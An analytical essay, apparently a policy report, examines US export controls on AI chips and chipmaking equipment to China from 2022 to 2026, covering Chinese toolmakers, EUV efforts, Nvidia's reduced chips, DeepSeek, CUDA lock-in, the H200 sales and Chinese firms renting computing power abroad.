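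At the same time, Chinese chipmakers bought more Chinese tools. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that these tools' share of installed equipment rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. They made up only 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment, according to Lee (2026), in *One in Three Tools in Chinese Chip Factories Is "Made in China"*. The lower figure suggests that Chinese tools are cheaper on average, probably because they do less demanding jobs.

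Chinese firms' gains are uneven. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that they gained most in ion implanters and in tools for deposition, etching and cleaning. Lithography remained among their weakest segments, and they lost some of the market for tools that test and package finished chips.

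The refusal to sell was one reason for the gains. Another may have been an unpublished Chinese rule, reported by Reuters in December 2025, that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity must buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Beijing might have imposed such a rule without American controls, as it did to protect other industries, but the controls made it much easier to justify.

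The AI boom also helped Chinese toolmakers. Leading foreign suppliers of deposition, etching and testing tools now take up to 24 months to deliver, according to *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026), so even a factory that can legally buy foreign tools may choose Chinese ones. Lee gives both the American controls and this shortage as causes. Nobody has separated their effects, so the ten-point rise in 2025 is weak evidence of what the controls achieved on their own.

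China's chip-tool makers are growing but are not very profitable. Of the ten listed firms that Hsiao (2026) examined in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, nine increased their revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their margins. Their customers still need foreign tools for the hardest work. YMTC, China's leading maker of storage memory, wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese but relies on foreign ones for its advanced chips, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

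### A Chinese EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese by components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 watts, compared with roughly 250 watts in ASML's earlier production machines. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, so the factory makes fewer chips. A complete machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre.

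Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought that Beijing might be publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. ASML shipped EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until 2019. China can go faster because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it, but ASML had the advantage of being able to buy the best mirrors and lasers from Germany.

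### SMIC without EUV

SMIC has got further with DUV than many people expected. It now has a 5-nanometre-class process, one generation beyond the one used for the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. According to the Asia Society commentary, the process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and the share of chips that work is about a third of TSMC's. TSMC has since moved on to 3 and then 2 nanometres.

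SMIC does not publish its capacity for advanced chips, but Huawei's output gives a rough idea of how much capacity Huawei needs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies about 2.1 million dies for the Ascend 950. A wafer holds about 140 dies of that size. If only one in five worked, SMIC would have to process a little over 6,000 wafers a month, while a large factory can handle 50,000 or more. Phone processors also use the same production lines, and bigger or denser AI chips would need more wafers. Still, the shortage of EUV machines probably limits the quality of Huawei's chips more than the number it can make this year.

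### High-bandwidth memory

The number of good AI chips depends more on high-bandwidth memory. Washington has banned its sale to China since December 2024, so Huawei has relied heavily on its stockpile. Manufacturers make this memory by thinning memory dies, stacking them and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. The process depends more on etching, deposition and bonding than on EUV, so it is closer to what Chinese toolmakers already do well.

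China also has a company, CXMT, that can plausibly make high-bandwidth memory. CSIS reports that CXMT raised China's share of the world memory market from almost nothing to 5% in about five years, growth that began well before the ban. But ordinary memory is much easier to make than these high-bandwidth stacks. The Asia Society commentary says that Chinese firms cannot yet supply enough high-bandwidth memory, or enough of the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor, to keep pace with the United States.

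Memory is therefore a better near-term test of the self-reliance claim than EUV. If refusing to sell does bring substitutes sooner, Chinese memory should start to replace the stockpile of foreign memory within a few years. That shift is beginning with the Ascend chips that Huawei is making this year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

### Selling chips and refusing machines

ITIF's case for selling China chips but not chipmaking machines depends on the machines being easier to control. Factories make chips by the million, and smugglers can hide them. CSIS points out that the machines are heavy, few in number, and hard to move, install and maintain.

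Selling tools also gives the seller leverage over the buyer after the sale, which selling chips mostly does not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think China's most advanced factories would have no working foreign tools within a year if this support stopped. In this industry, selling to China has created a dependence that Washington and its allies could use.

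It is uncertain how long that hold would last. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. A Chinese firm, RSLaser, might supply light sources for ASML's machines, and unauthorised suppliers already copy many parts. ChinaTalk expects these workarounds to keep factories running for a time, but thinks losing the lithography machines themselves could stop advanced chipmaking in China for some years. IO+ cites a worry that Chinese firms would take the machines apart and copy them. The Soviet gas industry got through a shorter interruption in 1982 by using its stock of spare parts.

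ASML makes the standard argument against a blockade, that it would only make China develop its own machines faster, according to Phoenix's *US Plans Tighter Chip Tool Exports to China* (2026). ASML has an interest in saying so, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that, whatever Washington does, Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then drive ASML out. Etching partly supports ASML's argument, because Chinese etching tools were already good when the controls gave them more customers. But after seven years of being refused EUV machines, China still has no usable one of its own. Even if the refusal made Chinese engineers start work on EUV years earlier, Chinese factories have had to do without it throughout the AI boom.

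Bans on chipmaking machines also encourage China to build substitutes, but some substitutes take much longer than others. A ban on an etching tool that China can nearly match may soon help Chinese toolmakers more than it holds back Chinese chipmaking. A ban on EUV machines causes a delay long enough to matter, even if it speeds up work on a substitute.

None of this shows that Washington should also sell chips. Sales might take orders away from Huawei, as ITIF hopes, but AI chips use so few wafers that Chinese toolmakers would lose little business. More fundamentally, the Asia Society commentary objects that an Nvidia module contains a processor and memory that China cannot make in quantity, so selling it gives China much of the computing power that the ban on machines was meant to withhold. Whether selling chips while refusing to sell machines makes sense depends on the aim. It could keep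 China's chip industry behind for a long time, but it would do little to limit Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

### The MATCH Act

Washington stopped American toolmakers from servicing their machines in China's advanced factories, but Japan and the Netherlands did not impose the same rule on their firms. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close that gap. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls. If they did not, Washington would claim authority over any foreign machine that contains American technology, much as it did over TSMC's chips for Huawei.

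As introduced, Rep. Baumgartner's bill would have banned the sale of immersion DUV machines and some etching tools anywhere in China and placed restrictions on all sales and servicing for five companies, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment later removed the blanket ban on the etching tools.

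In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed a milder text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) would give allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and the law would expire after five years. Officials would review the list of essential machines every year and would have to consider whether China could make comparable ones in large numbers. Under that test, lithography machines would probably stay on the list much longer than etching machines.

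ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+, which puts the company's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France and four other EU countries opposed the bill at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, and that the EU's trade chief said allies must agree on controls, not have them imposed. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that European governments would resist as strongly as they did over the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, because the bill threatens particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply.

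The act was not yet law on 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among upcoming legislation. Its backers hope to pass it as part of the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip controls to that bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control measures. Congress had not released the final text, so the rules on tools could still change.

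## Nvidia's reduced chips in China, 2022 to 2025

Between October 2022 and August 2025, the United States mostly compromised between selling AI chips to China and refusing to sell them. It banned sales of Nvidia's best chips but allowed weaker ones that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If selling to a rival keeps it dependent, these chips should have kept Chinese developers on Nvidia's CUDA software while leaving them with less computing power than their American competitors.

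### What each rule limited

An AI chip's usefulness depends largely on how fast it calculates, exchanges data with other chips, and reads from memory. The speed of data exchange matters most in training, because thousands of chips work on the same model and must keep combining their results. Memory speed matters most in inference, because the computer must reread much of the model from memory for every word or part of a word it writes.

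In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule scores each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. The rule required a licence only if a chip scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more.

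Nvidia's A100 was just over the limit on computing speed and exactly at the limit on the speed of its link to other chips, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two speeds. In late 2022 it began selling China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had a slower link. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link to other chips | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Legal sales to China |
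|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 | Late 2022 to autumn 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.4 | Never |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.4 | 2023, until autumn |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 | Early 2024 to April 2025 |

The H800 scored more than three times the performance limit but was still legal to export. A Chinese company that trained on H800s was at a disadvantage only when its chips exchanged data, and good engineers could reduce that disadvantage.

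The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test a year later. Link speed no longer mattered, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. The Bureau also began to measure performance density, the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, so that companies could not sell several small chips, each under the limit, for customers to use together. The rule also controlled a lower tier of chips, for which Export Compliance Daily gives two thresholds: a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. According to the Bureau, chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

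Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It scored 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density was about 2.9. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, said it had 14% of the processing speed of Nvidia's high-end chip. But the 2023 rule did not limit links or memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and slightly faster memory. The H20 ran large models well but was poorly suited to training them.

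The Bureau rejected a request for longer notice of new rules, because six months' warning in 2022 would have let Chinese users stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. But it had left the A800 and H800 on sale for about a year, which gave Chinese users much the same opportunity to stockpile AI chips. The Bureau had also heard an early version of the self-reliance argument when a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American products if the controls were too broad. It answered that it shared concerns about controls that only the United States imposed, and would keep such controls as focused as possible.

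### DeepSeek's early 2025 models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It had built R1 on V3, a model released the previous month. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips, but it was still very low for such a good model. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of its market value, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

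Some people concluded that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient, and there is good technical evidence for this. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. These sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them, and the H800's link was less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers limited each piece of text to four of the servers that held the model. They also assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication, so that data could move while the other units calculated. Engineers with H100s would have had less reason to spend months on this problem. According to Phenomenal World, the restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

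Others concluded that DeepSeek had succeeded because of the chips Nvidia sold it. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, and DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. According to Phenomenal World, a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had also bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that thought the V3 computer probably violated a separate rule on the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

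DeepSeek says it used H800s, American chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until autumn 2023. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips, and stronger evidence of how generous the 2022 limits were. Phenomenal World argues that the controls failed whether or not the ban worked, because DeepSeek either proved that it did not need American hardware or got it illegally, but this leaves out the legal sales.

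The two readings are compatible. The slow link probably explains why DeepSeek's engineers worked so hard on communication between chips, and the H800's fast processing explains why that work was enough. Neither reading supports the claim that refusing to sell makes a rival develop substitutes, because DeepSeek found better ways to use Nvidia's chips rather than replacing them. It also published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

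DeepSeek's success then increased Chinese demand for the H20, Nvidia's next reduced chip. Brookings reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models. A model like R1 writes thousands of words of reasoning for a single answer, so it needs a lot of inference, which the H20 did well. Officials had written the 2023 limits with training in mind, but by early 2025 developers needed a much larger share of their chips for inference.

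### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported in a stock market filing that the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited either speed. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, according to Fortune (2025).

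Nvidia warned that it might lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold H20s and on parts it had promised to buy. It ended up taking a $4.5 billion charge, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). Windsor thought Nvidia was unlikely to find buyers for the H20 in other markets because the chip was so slow. Designing a chip for one country had made Nvidia dependent on its customers there and on Washington's permission to sell to them.

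According to Smith and Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Huang lobbied President Trump against the ban at Trump's Florida home in April and again at the White House in July, when Trump agreed to lift it. The licences were slow to arrive, so Huang went back in August, and Trump agreed to speed them up in return for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Brookings. Nvidia was already working on the B30A, a considerably more powerful chip for China from its newest generation, Blackwell.

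Smith and Burack object that these sales also hurt American companies. Huang had said that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later tried to take this back. If it was true, every B30A made for China would use manufacturing capacity that could have supplied an American company. This objection does not apply to H20s that Nvidia had already made and could not sell elsewhere.

### What it takes to leave CUDA

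The lock-in to Nvidia comes from the software that trains and runs a model, not from the numbers in the trained model. Most developers write their programs in a general toolkit such as PyTorch, which works with many kinds of chip. When a program calls for an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers, PyTorch runs a routine written for the chip in use. On Nvidia's chips, that routine comes from CUDA.

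To move a model, engineers first need equivalent routines for the new chip. Common ones usually exist, but a developer that has invented its own methods, as DeepSeek has, must rewrite the routines behind them. The new chip may also lack a number format that the model uses. To save time and memory, DeepSeek did much of V3's training in an 8-bit format that Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support directly.

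Next, the engineers have to decide again how to divide the model among the chips, because the best division depends on each chip's memory and how fast the chips communicate. Finally, they test whether the model still gives the same results, because two chips can round numbers slightly differently, and in training these differences can build up over weeks.

Replacing Nvidia's chips is much easier for inference than for training. An inference system runs a finished model on relatively few chips, and if one fails, the operator can send the request to another. In a large training run, thousands of chips work together to constantly update the model's weights, so one fault can stop all of them. A company can therefore stop using Nvidia's chips for inference years before it can stop using them for training.

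### Who has switched

The clearest successes in moving away from Nvidia's chips are American. According to Just Security, Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia's chips but had moved most of its computing to other chips by 2025, mainly Amazon's Trainium and also Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind made its early breakthroughs on Nvidia's chips and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs. A well-staffed developer can evidently leave CUDA if it has a good alternative.

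But these companies had unusually good alternatives. Google has spent about a decade developing TPUs, Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic, and TSMC makes their chips with far better processes than SMIC has. A Chinese developer that leaves Nvidia usually has to accept a worse chip as well as new software.

DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascend chips partly because of lock-in and partly because of weaknesses in the Ascend system itself. According to Smith and Burack, DeepSeek had to delay the model because of "persistent technical issues", including unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software. Only the software problem is a form of lock-in. The unstable chips and slow links would have caused trouble even if DeepSeek had never used CUDA.

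DeepSeek did better with V4, which Brookings describes as close to the frontier and optimised to run on Ascend. That is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer can move inference away from CUDA, but it does not show that DeepSeek could train such a model without Nvidia. Brookings goes further, saying that one reason for Beijing's refusals is that China's AI companies do not need American chips. But it also says that these companies would be delighted to have more of them, and that a shortage of computing power keeps their models months behind.

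Moving the software also doesn't produce more chips. An analyst interviewed in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said that in November 2026, DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

Another reason Chinese technology companies hesitate to buy Huawei's chips is that Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models. Brookings notes that they would rather not rely on it, and some companies are designing their own chips. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count that Alibaba's chip unit shipped about 265,000 AI cards (circuit boards that carry an AI chip) in 2025 and Baidu's shipped about 116,000. If each company develops its own platform, programmers will have to learn several sets of tools, and none of the platforms may attract enough users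 to rival CUDA. Just Security mentions a cheaper approach that Huawei is also funding, technology that lets CUDA programs run on other chips. That would weaken Nvidia's lock-in without requiring developers to give up the software they know.

### Nvidia's market share: 95%, 55% or nothing

In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He repeated the claim in a later interview, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, and added that the controls had "already largely backfired". But Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm quoted by Kok and colleagues, says that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

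Huang's 95% figure is for Nvidia's market share in China before the controls. In May 2025, he said Nvidia had held that share four years earlier and now held 50%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Nvidia loses 95% of the Chinese AI market!* (2025). His figure of zero is for October 2025, when Nvidia was no longer selling China the AI chips it had designed for that market. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, quotes him as saying that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that all its financial forecasts assumed no sales there.

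Hutong's figure covers all of 2025, including the months before the H20 ban, so Nvidia could have made more than half of the year's sales in China and still have been selling nothing there by October. The figure matches IDC's count, in which Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards that reached China that year.

But the difference in dates can't explain the whole gap. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia shipments in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. If the two counts are comparable, Nvidia shipped nearly a million more in the second half, when it was selling China few or no H20s, so IDC must be counting products besides the H20.

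IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to Phoenix's *Nvidia's Share of China's Data-Centre AI Chip Market Falls to 34%* (2026). Nvidia cannot legally sell those two chips to China, so any that arrived were probably smuggled. The other products IDC counted may be cards too weak to need a licence. Huang would have no reason to count smuggled chips, and he may not have been thinking of the weaker cards.

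The brokerage Bernstein separately estimated Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024, according to 3DTested, and at about 40% in 2025, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein may be measuring share by revenue, in which case one powerful chip can count for more than several cheap cards.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Who gives the figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
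| About 2021 | 95% | Huang | The market before the controls |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein | Estimate for the year |
| May 2025 | 50% | Huang | Position just after the H20 ban |
| 2025 | 55% | IDC and Hutong | The whole year; IDC counts cards shipped |
| 2025 | About 40% | Bernstein | Estimate for the year |
| October 2025 | 0% | Huang | Current sales of Nvidia's AI chips for China |
| January–June 2026 | 34% | IDC | Cards shipped, including unspecified products |

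Nvidia lost much of its share of the Chinese market while it could still sell there. It almost always had a reduced chip on sale in China from late 2022 to April 2025, and Brookings estimates that the H20 alone earned it $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. If Huang's and Bernstein's figures are roughly comparable, Nvidia's share fell by nearly thirty percentage points before the H20 ban. This counts against the claim that sales keep a rival dependent, at least when the seller offers deliberately weakened goods.

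Supporters of selling can reply that Nvidia would have kept the market with better chips. It remained the largest supplier even with the H20, and its share fell much faster once sales stopped. The Chinese state also influenced the result. Khaleej Times reported that provincial governments built AI computing centres in 2025, often with an implicit instruction to buy Chinese. Some buyers therefore left Nvidia because officials wanted them to, so their leaving is weak evidence of how hard it was to leave CUDA.

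### Lutnick's remark and Beijing's response

In July 2025, as Washington was lifting the H20 ban, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the new policy was to sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". He described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or switch it off. The concern had some basis, because members of the US Congress had recently proposed that exported AI chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials then told companies to avoid the H20, citing security. Brookings says that Nvidia never sold any H20s to China after the reversal, and that it stopped making them. If so, the American government earned nothing from its 15% share.

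Phenomenal World attributes the guidance against the H20 to Lutnick's choice of words. His talk of addicting the Chinese angered officials in Beijing because it recalled the nineteenth century, when British warships forced China to accept opium imports.

Anger may explain the timing, but Beijing already had stronger reasons to object. According to Smith and Burack, President Xi Jinping had called in 2020 for Chinese products to replace imports and end the country's reliance on foreign technology. Just Security mentions energy-efficiency rules that discouraged the use of some American chips. In April, three months before Lutnick spoke, Washington had cut off the H20 with almost no notice. Brookings traces Beijing's distrust to that cutoff. Chinese officials concluded that if their companies learned to make competitive models with an American chip, Washington would block that chip too.

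So Lutnick's remark probably did not defeat the strategy by itself. Lock-in develops because companies and programmers each gain by choosing the best chip available, while the risk of a cut-off falls on the country as a whole. A government worried about that risk can overrule its companies, and the Chinese government was worried long before anyone in Washington spoke of addiction. Keeping quiet would have helped only if Chinese officials had not noticed how much their developers relied on CUDA.

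The remark may still have done some harm. Until then, officials in Beijing who wanted to let companies buy the H20 could have argued that Washington had reversed the ban to please Nvidia or improve trade relations. That argument became much harder to make after Lutnick said dependence was the purpose of the sales.

Accounts differ on which Nvidia chips Beijing banned. Phenomenal World says the internet regulator banned purchases of all of them a few weeks after the guidance on the H20. Smith and Burack say the bans covered the H20 and another reduced chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and that Beijing left open the possibility of importing the more powerful B30A. If they are right, Beijing was willing to depend on American chips for a while longer, but only those that Chinese companies could not yet replace.

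## The H200 and rented computing power, December 2025 to November 2026

When Beijing rejected the H20 in 2025, it was unclear whether China objected to relying on American chips or only to relying on weak ones. The H200 came closer to testing this because it was a standard Nvidia product and far more powerful than the H20. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that China could buy it. Chinese companies were also renting Nvidia chips in other countries, including some better than the H200, and Washington did little to stop them until November 2026.

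### Washington's offer

Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 only to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. He had accepted 15% on the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

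The 25% charge was a tariff, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States, pay the tariff, and send them to China. Washington probably chose this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's limit at 100,000 chips, so the ten could have bought about a million.

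McGuire had warned the Council on Foreign Relations in December that Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in 2026. He estimated that this would at least triple the computing power China could add at home that year. He also thought more chips could allow China to start building data centres abroad to compete with American ones, which it had not yet done.

Supporters of the sale hoped it would draw orders away from Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the sale would add to China's computing power and probably do little to slow Chinese chipmaking. Huawei's position in 2026 supports that view, because it could not make enough chips to meet demand. A company that bought H200s would mostly have used them in addition to Huawei's Ascend chips rather than in place of them.

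### What Beijing let in

Beijing let no Chinese company buy the H200 for at least five months, according to a May news report reposted by Low (*China Spurns Nvidia AI Chip Trump Says It Has Permission To Buy*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

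That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be under 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes these details to the technology publication The Information.

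The limit makes sense as industrial policy, because it is much easier to move inference than training away from Nvidia's chips. Beijing was letting in American chips for the work Chinese chips did worst and reserving the rest of the market for Chinese companies. In 1973 the CIA expected Moscow to divide the work between imported computers and Ryads in much the same way.

In August ByteDance and Tencent each received their first H200s, about 10,000 apiece, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

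By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The chips in Hong Kong had roughly the processing power of 600,000 H100s.

The shortage had pushed up prices on the mainland. At the end of October sellers were asking over six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. They were asking over 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

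Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the previous year's server price, roughly $37,000 a chip, that would buy about 65,000 H200s. Even at half that price, the quarter's sales could not have included most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

These sales came to about half of what the H20 had earned in its last full quarter. They came after Brookings had declared in June that American companies had lost the Chinese market for good. In October, Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with American rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly three times the chip revenue that Fox News expects Huawei to earn in 2026. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing had banned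 purchases of a similar card in 2025. But Nvidia clearly still had customers in China, even if Beijing no longer let it sell to them freely.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and that its forecast for the next quarter included none. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned the previous week, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. By then, according to Kok and colleagues, its board had set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export control compliance. Either Beijing's import limits or pressure from Washington could explain the halt.

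### Was Beijing bargaining?

McGuire doubted in October 2025 that China was serious about rejecting American chips. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) reports his estimate that China could make 1% to 4% as many 7-nanometre chips as the United States. On that estimate, turning down American chips altogether would cripple China's own AI industry. He thought Beijing was probably refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get Blackwell chips instead.

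The news report that Low reposted gave a similar explanation for China's refusal of the H200 in the spring. It said Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, but if they bought American ones, it wanted them to get the best. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations had said in December that China might respond to Trump's offer by demanding Blackwell chips.

Others thought Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that Chinese officials would rather have companies buy domestic chips, even when those chips are worse. On that view, the American ban had been giving Beijing the protected market it wanted.

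ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the debate inside China, reports that Chinese commentators also feared the H200 would tie the country's AI development to a foreign supply that Washington could restrict at will. The sudden H20 ban made this fear reasonable.

Beijing's behaviour since July fits the protection argument better. A government protecting Huawei would distinguish between training and inference, but one that was only holding out for Blackwell would have had little reason to. A bluff would also have been expensive, because Beijing kept 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while prices on the mainland tripled.

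But the two explanations could both be true, and bargaining may have had some effect. Less than six weeks after McGuire's remarks, Washington offered a far better chip than the H20. Trump had also met Xi and heard months of lobbying from Huang, so nobody can say how much the refusal contributed. Offering China Blackwell chips would be a clearer test of Beijing's motives, but Congress is trying to ban those sales.

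Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation thinks Beijing is divided. Huawei wants the government to block American chips, while Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek urgently need them. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises his conclusion that China wants to get rid of Nvidia's chips eventually but cannot do without them yet. This explains why Beijing has blocked and readmitted the chips several times since mid-2025, which neither a firm ban nor a simple wish for better chips would explain.

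### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips located in other countries. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia could buy Nvidia servers and lease them to ByteDance. Engineers in Beijing would send their data and programs over the internet, train a model on the servers, and copy it back. American rules covered the export of chips far more clearly than the use of chips that stayed outside China, so Chinese companies could rent chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell them.

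Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress puts the figure at 23%. Chinese companies have signed multi-year leases worth billions of dollars, mostly in Southeast Asia.

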